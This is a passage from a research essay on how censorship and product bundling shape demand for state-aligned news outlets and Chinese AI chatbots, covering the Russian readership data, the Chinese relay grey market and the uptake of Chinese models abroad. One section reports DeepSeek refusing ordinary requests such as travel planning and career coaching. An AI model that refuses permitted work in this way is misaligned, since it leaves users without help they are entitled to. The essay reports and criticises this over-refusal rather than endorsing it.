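Simonov and Rao collected 3.9 million articles that 48 Russian-language outlets published between April 2013 and March 2015. The state or members of the ruling party owned ten of the outlets. Another twenty were formally independent but open to pressure, for instance through their owners. Ten were independent, and eight were Ukrainian or international. Simonov and Rao also used browsing records from 284,574 people who had installed an Internet Explorer toolbar and agreed to share their data. The records show each page a person opened and the link that led there.

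The researchers measured two kinds of slant. To find omitted stories, they searched for names that government-controlled outlets used much less than independent ones did. They found 128 names, including the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and nearly all were connected with protest, opposition or corruption. The share of coverage that government-controlled outlets gave these subjects was about 42% of the share that independent outlets gave them. The method compares outlets with each other, so it misses any subject that the independent outlets were also afraid to cover.

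The other kind of slant was framing, which Simonov and Rao measured in articles about the Ukraine crisis. Government-controlled outlets wrote of Crimea's "reunion" with Russia, while Ukrainian outlets called it an "annexation". The researchers scored each outlet by how often it used such loaded words, and the scores correlated closely with ratings by two research assistants (0.84).

To separate readers' taste for slant from their other reasons for choosing an outlet, Simonov and Rao compared days. When nothing politically sensitive has happened, an outlet's politics hardly show, and readers choose it for other reasons. When there is a lot of sensitive news, the outlets' coverage diverges, and any movement of readers between them indicates which coverage they prefer. In simplified form, the value of an outlet to a reader on a given day is

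α + T × c × (β + γ × k)

Here α is the reader's taste for the outlet regardless of the day's news. T is the share of that day's news across the market that covers a sensitive topic, and c is the share of its own coverage that the outlet usually gives to the topic. The framing score k is higher when the outlet's language is less pro-government. β is the reader's taste for reading about the topic at all, and γ is the reader's taste for less pro-government framing. On a day without sensitive news, T is zero and only α remains.

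The full model also allows for people who read the other side's coverage to see through the slant. On days with a lot of Ukraine news, about 40% of readers did this, while the rest moved towards outlets that resembled each other.

### A mild distaste and a strong attachment

Simonov and Rao estimated the news tastes of 10,000 people drawn at random from those who had read news on at least ten days. About 59% preferred news of protest, opposition and corruption to non-sensitive news, and 55% preferred less pro-government framing of Ukraine. But 88% had a stronger lasting taste for the government-controlled outlets than for the independent ones.

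Readers' distaste for the slant is therefore easy to overstate. About 45% of readers leaned towards the government's framing, and the average preference against it was only about an eighth of the standard deviation between readers. Nearly all readers liked the state-controlled websites apart from their slant.

Simulated market shares, which count reading no news as an option, show the effect on readership. On a day without sensitive news, government-controlled outlets had 14.3% of the market and independent outlets 10.8%. On a day with very heavy news of protest and corruption, the independents rose to 12.7%, but the government-controlled outlets still led with 14.7%. Heavy news from Ukraine slightly widened the government-controlled outlets' lead because they covered the subject so much. Ukrainian outlets more than doubled their share on such days, but only to 3.1%.

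Simonov and Rao then simulated how the government-controlled outlets would have fared without their slant. If they had covered sensitive news as the independents did, their average share would have risen from 15.6% to 17.9%. The slant therefore lost them readers, but the government could easily afford the lost advertising revenue, which was at most $15.6 million a year. Its subsidies to mass media were $1.21 billion in 2015. If the outlets had kept their slant but readers had been only as attached to them as to independent outlets, their share would have fallen to 7.1%, a change more than three and a half times as large as the one from removing the slant.

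### What keeps readers in place

The lasting taste α combines everything about an outlet that does not change with the day's news. To see what it consists of, Simonov and Rao re-estimated the model without certain kinds of visits to government-controlled outlets and simulated a day without sensitive news.

| Visits left out | Share of government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Those starting on videos or special projects | 13.7% |
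| Those arriving through Yandex | 10.2% |
| Those starting on a non-sensitive article | 9.2% |
| All those arriving through links from other websites | 7.8% |

*Simulated market share on a day without sensitive news. The categories overlap, so the reductions cannot be added up. Source: Simonov and Rao.*

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, whose front page displayed five news stories chosen by its aggregator, Yandex News. It supplied about 26% of traffic to government-controlled outlets and 15.5% of traffic to independent ones. Simonov and Rao found little evidence that the government was manipulating these links at the time. Pressure on Yandex increased in 2016 and 2017, when a new law made aggregators responsible for the news they carried.

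Ordinary coverage mattered just as much. People came for news about celebrities, sport and foreign events, and the average government-controlled outlet published 161 articles a day, twice as many as the average independent one. A person who read a second article that day had a 54% chance of reading it on the same site. Readers also read sensitive and non-sensitive stories in roughly the proportions in which the outlet published them, so someone who came for football could easily end up reading the government's account of Crimea.

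Day-to-day habit had a weaker effect. When the researchers controlled for whether a reader had visited the outlet the day before, the share fell only to 13.5%. A habit built up over years would not show in this test. They also did not measure how quickly outlets reported, though speed could work in the same way. Yandex News favoured current, popular and widely covered stories, and an outlet that publishes early and often is more likely to have an article ready when Yandex chooses which articles to link to.

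These simulations probably exaggerate the effect of links, because some people who came through Yandex would have typed in the address if the link had not been there. Simonov and Rao call this evidence correlational.

The estimate of α depends on Simonov and Rao's assumption that frequent readers know each outlet's political position. If many do not, the model counts the effect of their ignorance as attachment and understates how much they would mind the slant if they knew of it. The Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment similarly undervalued news they had never tried. Some of the attachment may also be political. A patriotic reader who prefers a state outlet every day, whatever the news, adds to α and not to γ. Simonov and Rao found that readers' lasting tastes were more alike for outlets with similar politics, as one would expect if some attachment were political.

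The sample leans towards older people and readers of business news. It overrepresents the audience of the independent business site rbc.ru, so attachment to government-controlled outlets was probably stronger than the sample suggests. It also includes only people who read news online. In 2014, 23% of Russians named the internet as their main source of news, while 60% named television, which the government controlled more tightly.

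### When the government has to buy silence

Independent outlets play a different role in the best-known economic model of media capture, Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006). The paper examines when a government can keep a damaging story out of the press without formal censorship. In the model, several outlets have the same verifiable story about a politician in office. Audiences want the story, and the outlets that publish it share total revenue of A. The politician can offer each outlet cash or favours, such as a helpful regulation, to keep quiet.

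Suppose a politician wants to suppress a story worth $12 million, and three outlets could publish it. If all three publish, each earns $4 million. But if two accept money to stay silent, the third can earn the full $12 million by publishing alone. Every outlet is in this position, so the politician has to offer each one $12 million, or $36 million in all. If staying in office is worth only $30 million to the politician, the press stays free. With two outlets, silence would cost $24 million, and the politician would pay it.

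In general, the politician captures the press when

n × τ × A ≤ r

where n is the number of outlets, r is the value of staying in office, and τ is what it costs the politician to deliver one dollar of benefit to an outlet. Laws against bribery and dispersed ownership raise τ, while state ownership lowers it. If τ were 1.5 in the example, silencing even two outlets would cost $36 million, and the politician would give up. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 elsewhere. They warn that the comparison cannot show cause and effect.

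In this model, a single outlet that publishes is enough to inform every voter. Russia had several such outlets in 2014, but Simonov and Rao estimate that government-controlled outlets kept 34% of online readers' news attention. Their share was still 31.5% among readers who preferred more news of protest and corruption, on days when such news was abundant. The government did not have to silence every independent outlet, because so many readers would not go to them. It still put pressure on them, and the management of rbc.ru changed in 2016 as a result. Gehlbach, Lokot and Shirikov describe a later market in which the Kremlin firmly controls the mainstream media and only a few independent outlets remain. Perhaps the authorities applied this pressure because they doubted that readers would stay with government-controlled outlets.

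In Besley and Prat's model, having more outlets protects against capture because the government must pay each one to stay silent. A law that binds every outlet removes this protection. Suppose, changing their example, that publishing the story carries a 60% chance of closure and each outlet's business is worth $40 million. An outlet that publishes alone gains $12 million but has an expected loss of $24 million, so all three stay quiet without the government paying any of them. Adding outlets would not change this, because each would face the same comparison and the government would still pay nothing for their silence.

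Having more outlets could still help if there were too many for the government to watch, since each would be less likely to be punished. This is less likely to happen with chatbots in China, where a filing requirement identifies the larger services before they open. An outlet abroad, beyond the reach of the law, would also report what domestic outlets leave out, but the government can block it.

### When readers want the slant

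In Besley and Prat's model, audiences reward outlets that publish suppressed stories, so demand works against the government. But in *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) found that audiences in the United States rewarded newspapers for agreeing with them. Where readers share the government's politics, we would therefore expect demand to work in the government's favor.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of Congress in 2005. Republicans there said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They found 1,000 such partisan phrases and counted them in the news coverage of 433 daily papers. Among the 290 papers with suitable local sales figures, right-leaning ones sold relatively better in Republican postal districts than in Democratic ones, even within a single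 city's market.

The average newspaper's slant was close to the profit-maximising one. Moving one standard deviation away from that point would have reduced its circulation by about 18%, though the estimate is imprecise. Within states, readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in measured slant, while owners' politics explained 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the rest is probably noise in the measure. Newspapers may also have shaped their readers' politics, but the link between slant and local politics held when Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted local politics from church attendance, which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect. They also found no sign that papers leaned towards the party of local officeholders.

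Readers can shape political content where the state does not dictate it, but they may use this power to get more slant. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) found that American households in the early twentieth century also preferred like-minded news, and that newspapers chose a party partly to stand apart from their competitors. This competition produces value pluralism across the market without making any one paper neutral. In Russia, an outlet free of government control could still have found many readers for the government's framing among the 45% who leaned towards it.

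Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that their results may not extend to countries with more state ownership or less press freedom. They note that even in the United States, owners' preferences can outweigh readers' on subjects that matter greatly to owners and little to readers. For example, newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favorably. State-imposed restrictions on chatbots may often fit this pattern, since governments care intensely about a few topics that most users rarely raise.

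### From news sites to assistants

Applying these studies to AI assistants is again an inference. Bundling seems most likely to carry over. Simonov and Rao found that readers mostly chose an outlet as a whole rather than using separate outlets for politics and everything else. An assistant bundles a much wider range of uses, since the same subscription may cover debugging a program, drafting a letter and answering a question about Tiananmen. For someone who bought it to write code, the political answers are a very small part of its value. In the notation above, T × c is close to zero for most users on most days, so their choice depends mainly on α.

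Good performance on everyday tasks would then keep users with an assistant despite its political restrictions, as sport and celebrity news kept readers with the Russian state's outlets. In the user's inequality, this advantage is Q, the value of whatever the rival does worse. A low price has the same effect through Δp, as with the cheap Chinese models that businesses abroad adopt. A government could therefore protect its restrictions without banning any product, by helping domestic companies build better or cheaper assistants.

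Two of the Russian mechanisms have plausible counterparts among AI assistants. An assistant that comes installed on a phone, or inside the software people use at work, would gain users the way outlets gained readers through Yandex. People who already have an assistant open for work will probably also ask it the occasional political question, so the restriction affects people who never chose the product for its politics.

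Other differences from the Russian news market would make switching harder for users of assistants. Russian readers paid nothing and left no history behind when they changed sites. They could compare headlines about the same event, whereas a chatbot's answer is private and doesn't appear beside a competitor's. But users can combine assistants, as Russian readers combined outlets. On days when frequent readers visited more than one outlet, they visited 2.7 on average.

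A quality or price advantage protects a provider from losing users over its restrictions only while the advantage lasts. A provider that falls behind at coding will lose programmers regardless of its politics, and those who move to an unrestricted rival will escape the restriction without giving anything up. Their departure would give the provider little reason to drop the restriction, and it would more likely try to get better at coding.

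## The Chinese grey market for American chatbots

Some people in mainland China already pay for American chatbots, although nobody can legally sell them there. They buy from shops on Taobao, the country's largest online marketplace, or from websites that forward their requests to the American companies. At least for some tasks, these buyers choose American chatbots over the only providers Chinese law lets them use. Their purchases could show what Chinese users will give up for a model their government does not control. But they may be paying for better code rather than franker answers. The Chinese government is also not the only party keeping these products out.

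Zilan Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* describes the Chinese and American restrictions as they stood in spring 2025. The Chinese government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, citing political content, but the firewall also made Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini unreachable. OpenAI did not let customers in China connect their software to its models, though businesses there could still get them through Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic blocked Claude inside China but accepted Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad as customers.

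Anthropic has since become stricter. In September 2025 it barred any business more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever the business operates, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Even if Beijing opened the firewall, people in China who want Claude would still need a reseller. The size of the trade therefore reflects American policy as well as Chinese censorship.

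### Prices and sales

The sellers Qian found on Taobao offered private accounts, cheaper shared accounts, and mirror sites, which give access to a chatbot without a VPN. They also resold access to the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, with usage billed by the token.

| Product | Grey-market price | Official price |
|---|---|---|
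| Claude Pro, account on Anthropic's own site | 199 yuan ($27) a month | $20 a month |
| Claude Pro through a mirror site | 65 yuan ($9) a month | $20 a month |
| Resold API access | about 1 yuan ($0.14) per dollar of usage | $1 |

*Examples of prices on Taobao, spring 2025. Source: Qian.*

Sellers could undercut the official price by collecting free trial credits, buying other people's unused allowances and using educational discounts. Claude was the most popular of the models that shops could advertise openly. The leading Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales, with 7,000 repeat purchases. Some larger shops had over 30,000 repeat purchases, but they also sold image generators and ordinary software such as Zoom.

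Qian gives no total for the market, and a sale could be as small as one day's access. Even a hundred sellers as large as the leading one would have made only about 5 million sales between them. By comparison, Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had 345 million monthly users in March 2026.

By 2026 much of the trade was in API access, which programmers need for tools that write code. Resellers of this access are called "transfer stations" in Chinese and usually "relays" in English-language reports. Qian found Claude sold for as little as 10% of the official price. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 relays in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* and found median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit cost 425 yuan, or about $62.

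Relay operators can also keep customers' conversations and sell them as training data, and they can secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by the German research centre CISPA, which found widespread substitution. One product sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's own service scored almost 84%. In the worst case, she writes, the substitute is a Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen. A customer who paid for an American model would then get whatever restrictions are in the Chinese model's weights.

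### What the buyers wanted

A programmer who places no value on uncensored answers may still buy Claude because it writes better code. In the user's inequality, Q (the value of whatever the rival does worse) is then negative, and one cannot infer V from the purchase. To find out whether censorship matters to buyers, one has to look at the reasons they give.

Coding comes up most often. Many of the reviews Qian read came from computing students, some of whom credited Claude with helping them pass courses or get into doctoral programmes. American models were ahead at coding in June 2026, when they held the top six places in an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). The timing of purchases also suggests that buyers want new capabilities. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that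 cryptocurrency payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise above normal in the days after an American model launch. New models usually differ from their predecessors more in ability than in how freely they discuss Chinese politics. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, cannot confirm the cause, and some of the money may come from companies that collect the models' answers to train their own.

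Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student whose research group tested more than 400 relays, said in China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) that developers also use relays for convenience and price. One relay gives access to many companies' models without separate accounts or foreign payments, and it costs less than the official service.

Reliability was a motive in early 2025, when DeepSeek's servers were overloaded and users often got a "busy" message. Qian quotes a Chinese technology blog on people who were used to ChatGPT and could not tolerate the interruptions. Status is harder to detect as a motive. Qian describes a widespread fear in China that workers must master AI or lose their jobs to it. One entrepreneur with no background in AI used this fear to sell $6.8 million of courses in 2023. The same fear could make people want the most famous model whether or not they need it, but Qian reports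 no buyer who gave status as a reason.

Some users complained about censorship, which Qian counts as one of the two main obstacles to using DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused any question containing "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), even a request to list the party's economic experts. Users of the social network RedNote reported that it refused to help with travel plans and career coaching, and many could not work out why. One user told DeepSeek that an exam was finally over and that they had missed it, and DeepSeek declined to reply. Users had similar trouble with Qwen.

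Over-refusal of this kind makes people who never ask about politics aware of the restrictions. But these users wanted help with holidays and careers, so their complaints are better evidence of demand for more precise filtering than of demand for an end to censorship. DeepSeek could satisfy them while still refusing to discuss Tiananmen.

Chinese users could also avoid some of the censorship without leaving the legal market. Filtering was heaviest in DeepSeek's own app and website, and some RedNote users found Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao less censored.

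### Reluctance to pay for Doubao

In May 2026, ByteDance announced subscriptions to Doubao at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month (about $10, $29 and $73). The cheapest plan cost almost exactly what a mirror site had charged for Claude Pro a year earlier. Journalists from the South China Morning Post interviewed 12 AI users in mainland China, and 10 were reluctant to pay, according to The Star's *ByteDance's AI subscription gamble*. They objected to the price and to Doubao's weak performance on work tasks. A fund employee in Shenzhen said that if she had to pay for a productivity tool, she would rather subscribe to ChatGPT.

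None of these users gave censorship as a reason. Twelve interviews cannot rule it out, and people in China may be reluctant to raise it with a journalist. Still, users interviewed elsewhere had similar complaints. A student in Sixth Tone's *Bot for Profit* was thinking of leaving Doubao because it had become slow and forgot what she had told it within ten minutes. She said she would find another chatbot if Doubao charged, but worried about how long it would take to get used to a new one. Another student planned to stay with the free version and already used ChatGPT for harder writing.

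Users of other Chinese chatbots are also reluctant to pay. Morgan Stanley expected between 0.3% and 3% of Chinese chatbots' users to subscribe, compared with 5% for American chatbots in 2025. According to the analyst Poe Zhao, Chinese consumers tend to subscribe for one month when they need it for a project and then cancel. Only about one in seven of the Claude seller's sales was a repeat purchase, which would fit that pattern, though some customers may have moved to another shop.

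### When the censored model knows more

An uncensored model can also be worse at political questions. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* compared DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini on five situations that Chinese workers might face, including illegal overtime at technology companies in Hangzhou and a protest by delivery drivers. DeepSeek refused direct questions about strikes and independent unions, sometimes after displaying part of an answer. But it confirmed that the overtime was illegal and, unprompted, gave the addresses and phone numbers of local labour offices. After repeated attempts, it also gave the testers detailed advice on how colleagues could agree on demands and protect their representatives from retaliation.

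ChatGPT discussed all these subjects freely but mostly produced templates for petitions and complaints. It also advised workers to contact two campaigning organisations, but one had closed years earlier and the other operated from abroad. Gazzetta warns that trying to reach them could put a worker under surveillance. Gemini had more current information and clearly explained why the authorities crushed a 2018 attempt to form a union at the company Jasic in Shenzhen. For practical help, it usually advised workers to consult a lawyer, but most cannot afford one.

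The test was small, and Gazzetta published examples instead of scores. DeepSeek's answers varied between attempts, and a worker without the testers' time and skill would often have received only a refusal. But the test suggests that users who leave a censored model can lose local knowledge, even on the subjects the censor restricts. For someone with a wage dispute in Hangzhou, Q may well be positive.

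### The 2026 crackdown

Relays that have not completed the filing and security assessment required by the Interim Measures are illegal in China. Until 2026 the authorities mostly left them alone, and Qian judged in May that Beijing had little desire to keep its developers away from American models. That month a relay operator in Shanghai announced that he had closed his site after 37 days in police detention for illegally obtaining access to models. He was out on bail, expected a conviction, and could not refund his customers' balances. China Newsweek reported that other operators shut down after hearing the news. One wholesaler began requiring its resellers to have an internet licence, which they could get only through a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital.

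The Ministry of State Security followed on 8 June with a public warning, reproduced in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (方, 2026). The warning lists leaks of private data, cheap models sold as expensive ones, malicious software, and unapproved transfers of data abroad, but does not mention the political content of the answers. The ministry may have had reasons it did not publish, but its stated worries match what researchers found. Nine of the relays Liu's group tested inserted malicious code.

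Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that getting around a foreign platform's technical protections may count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese law. If he is right, Chinese police would be enforcing barriers that American companies put up, and an operator with more than 10,000 users and a monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison.

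It is not clear how much the crackdown reduced supply. In August, 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* reported a rough estimate by people in the trade that 60% to 70% of the relays found online had vanished within three months. But many small relays last only one to three months anyway before their operators disappear with customers' deposits and start again under another name, so much of the loss might have happened without police action.

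Later counts show that many relays survived. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days of scanning and later raised the figure to more than 80,000. These are counts of servers, not shops, and the increase may reflect a longer search rather than a growing market. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that in October an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to American models. The crackdown made the business riskier and probably drove out the more cautious sellers, but a determined buyer could still find one.

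### Pressure on Chinese providers

The grey market probably puts some downward pressure on Chinese companies' prices. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese companies have to compete with resold American models as well as with each other. The developer Zhipu charged $4.20 per million output tokens from its GLM-5.2 model, while reputable relays sold Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for $7.50. The argument is plausible, but competition among the Chinese companies could have produced low prices on its own, and the post does not separate the two effects.

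Chinese AI companies also have reason to improve their models' coding, since many buyers turn to American models for it. Some appear to have used the American models to do so. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) summarises a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of users' conversations with Claude, which a relay operator had stored, and used them to train its own models. It also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and collecting the answers. According to Anthropic, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were therefore reading Claude's replies. Anthropic also accused MiniMax, with which 안 discloses a business tie, of running a relay through a separate firm.

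If these accusations are right, the trade helps the Chinese providers it might have been expected to put pressure on. Customers who use Claude through a relay generate material that a Chinese company can use to train its own model to write better code. As that model improves, fewer programmers have a reason to leave, even though the company has conceded nothing on politics. ByteDance itself has reportedly used Claude through indirect channels (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

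The ordinary user has even less influence, because Doubao earns almost nothing from each one. Sixth Tone puts Doubao's revenue at less than 1 million yuan a day, or about 1 yuan a year for each monthly user. In the provider's inequality, m is therefore close to zero. It may be negative once the cost of computing is included, in which case ByteDance saves money when a free user leaves, though the company presumably hopes to earn more from its audience later. Disobeying the regulator could endanger ByteDance's advertising business, which is much larger than Doubao. Subscriptions would give users more influence, since one person on the cheapest annual plan, at 688 yuan, brings in as much as roughly 650 users do now, but the heavy users who subscribe will mostly be paying for help with work.

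None of these accounts describes a Chinese provider that loosened its political refusals to win users back. Some chatbots filter less than others, but there is no sign that users' complaints are the reason. In September 2026 the internet regulator instead reported that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had all tightened their review of training data and answers during a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and sexual or violent material, so the tighter review may not have involved politics.

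The grey market therefore seems to have served a minority, many of them programmers, without giving Chinese providers a reason to defy the state. Stronger demand might not have been enough either. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a rule that took effect in July 2026 made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw their AI companion apps. The companies complied even though users knew what they were losing and many grieved for it.

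## Chinese models in the world market

Outside China, people can use American chatbots without a VPN or a reseller, and no law requires them to use Chinese ones. Chinese companies have to compete for these users with rivals that Beijing does not control. If political censorship can lose a provider customers anywhere, it should do so in these markets.

In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), Wenhao Ma recalls that when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, many observers expected censorship to hold Chinese models back against Western ones. Ma argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since proved them wrong by building models that compete worldwide. An August 2026 article in the policy journal East Asia Forum argues nearly the opposite, describing censorship as a "stability tax", an unavoidable burden that the Chinese government's insistence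 on political control places on the country's AI ambitions. According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises the article, many governments and users distrust Chinese models however cheap and capable they are.

The disagreement is mainly about enterprises and consumers, since the East Asia Forum article accepts that developers often adopt Chinese open models, which perform comparably for less money. It argues that most large enterprises buy from American providers or through American cloud platforms, where Chinese models are much rarer, and that ordinary consumers outside China overwhelmingly choose American chatbots. Much of the argument relies on two figures about DeepSeek. The company's R1 model refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and estimated downloads of its app dropped to about 35 million in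 the first six months of 2026, compared with about 171 million in all of 2025.

### What the two figures measure

The download figures compare a full year with half a year. Average monthly downloads fell from about 14 million to just under 6 million, a drop of 59% rather than the 80% the totals suggest.

IANS does not name the firm behind the estimates, but they cannot cover every download. According to Tech Edition (2025), the research firm QuestMobile estimated that Chinese consumers downloaded DeepSeek 22.6 million times a month in the second quarter of 2025, down 72% from the first. That implies about 310 million downloads in China in six months, far more than the worldwide figure of 171 million for the whole year. The lower estimate probably leaves out the independent app stores that most Android users in China rely on, as the tracking firm Appfigures did for the rankings in Gulf News'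 *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*. If so, it mostly reflects users outside China, which makes it more relevant to the East Asia Forum argument than a true world total would be.

A larger problem is that downloads count people who install an app, not people who keep using it. DeepSeek had one of the most publicised launches of any app. It reached the top of Apple's store on 26 January 2025 and gained 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, more of them from India than from any other country. Almost any product would seem to be failing when compared with a year that began that way. The whole market was also slowing, but far too little to account for the drop. Worldwide downloads of the most popular chatbot apps were about 2% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the first such decline (Apptopia, 2026).

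Usage figures are more informative, but mixed. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world's chatbot users, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, while DeepSeek had less than 5%, according to Sensor Tower data in IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). Yet Sensor Tower (2026) also found that DeepSeek was one of three apps that together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent on assistant apps in the first quarter. Some of that time must have been spent in China, where about a third of DeepSeek's users lived in April 2025, according to an estimate in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DeepSeek was still one of the ten most used AI apps outside China in July 2026, according to 财讯网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026). The app seems to have kept a following abroad after most of the people who tried it out of curiosity had stopped using it.

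The 85% figure is a share of prompts chosen for their sensitivity, and it combines refusals with evasive answers. IANS gives neither the figure's source nor the list of prompts. Pan and Xu used their own 145 questions and recorded a refusal rate of about 36% for DeepSeek in Chinese. More sensitive questions will produce a higher rate from the same model, so both results may be right. Neither result measures how often ordinary users ask such questions, and the effect of censorship on demand depends on that at least as much as on the refusal rate.

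### What companies adopt, and why

Businesses have adopted Chinese models more readily than consumers have. The best-documented cases are in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published in November after an investigation they opened in April. Its three examples are the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track.

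Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

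The committees say companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American company offers an open-weight model that matches them at the price. The chairmen had already acknowledged these attractions in July, in a letter quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Both are Republicans who want American companies to stop depending on Chinese models, so they had reason to look for a less flattering explanation. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) identifies this remark as the main reason for the inquiry into Airbnb.

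Political content is not among these reasons, either as an attraction or a drawback, and it matters little for refunds or counting tins on a shelf. For such a company, V in the user's inequality is close to zero, so even a small saving outweighs it.

The investigation, however, examined only companies that had adopted Chinese models, so it would have missed any that rejected them because of the censorship. It can't show how many companies the censorship deterred, only that these three were not among them. The East Asia Forum article's claim about large enterprises could still be true, and some of them may have avoided Chinese models for political reasons.

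Broader counts also show heavy use of Chinese models, but not how many people use them. Geopolitical Monitor's *AI with Chinese Characteristics* reports that Chinese open models had 17.1% of worldwide model downloads in 2025 and American ones 15.7%. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen alone had passed 3 billion downloads by October 2026, and names Uber as a user. These are downloads of model weights, not of an app. They exceed the number of downloaders by an unknown margin, because an automated system may fetch the same files each time it starts, but one copy can serve millions of people, as Airbnb's presumably does.

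Revenue is harder to inflate. DeepSeek took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times as much as in all of 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Downloads of its app fell over the same months. Most of the revenue growth came from developers and businesses paying to use its models through the API, and DeepSeek raised its prices in late summer. Sacra's totals do not separate foreign customers from Chinese ones, but they are hard to reconcile with a general loss of trust in the company.

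### Data security, government bans and better rivals

People may avoid DeepSeek's app for several reasons at once. Under its privacy policy, the company collects and stores users' personal data in China, and its terms of service place the product under Chinese law. Download statistics don't distinguish a European who deletes the app for these reasons from one who deletes it after it refuses to answer a question about Taiwan.

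The House committees' cases help to roughly separate concerns about data security from concerns about political restrictions. The committees accept that Airbnb removes most of the risk of its customers' data reaching China by running Qwen on American servers. The restrictions in the model's weights remain unless Airbnb's engineers alter them. American companies have therefore been willing to use the models despite their political training, as long as the data stayed in the United States. This suggests that businesses worry more about data security. It is weak evidence about consumers, because people ask a general chatbot about politics more often than they ask a rental platform's support desk.

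Government bans have probably had a small direct effect. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems, which affects officials but not the public, and there are too few officials to explain a fall of more than 8 million downloads a month. The bans may also have put other people off by acting as a warning, but the statistics cannot show whether the public took that warning to be about spying or propaganda.

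That leaves competition from better products. Every large chatbot in China operates under the same censorship rules, so a user who leaves DeepSeek for a domestic rival is unlikely to be looking for political candour. The 72% fall in DeepSeek's downloads in 2025 came as consumers turned to apps designed for office work and study, according to Tech Edition. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026), using figures from the data firm Xsignal, reports that DeepSeek's monthly users in China fell by 15.9% to 139 million in July 2026, the largest monthly drop of the year. Most of the other leading apps also shrank that month, but Moonshot's Kimi grew by 62% after the release of its K3 model, which took first place in a public ranking for front-end web development, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July because demand far exceeded its computing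 capacity.

Censorship may have contributed even in China, because Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao filters much less than DeepSeek does. But DeepSeek lost nearly three quarters of its monthly downloads there, although all its rivals obey the same censor, so its 59% fall abroad does not need a political explanation. Outside China it faced ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were all improving quickly. The decline abroad is equally compatible with a stability tax of some size and with none. Measuring the tax would require two products that differ only in their political restrictions, and no such pair is on the market.

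### How often a user meets a refusal

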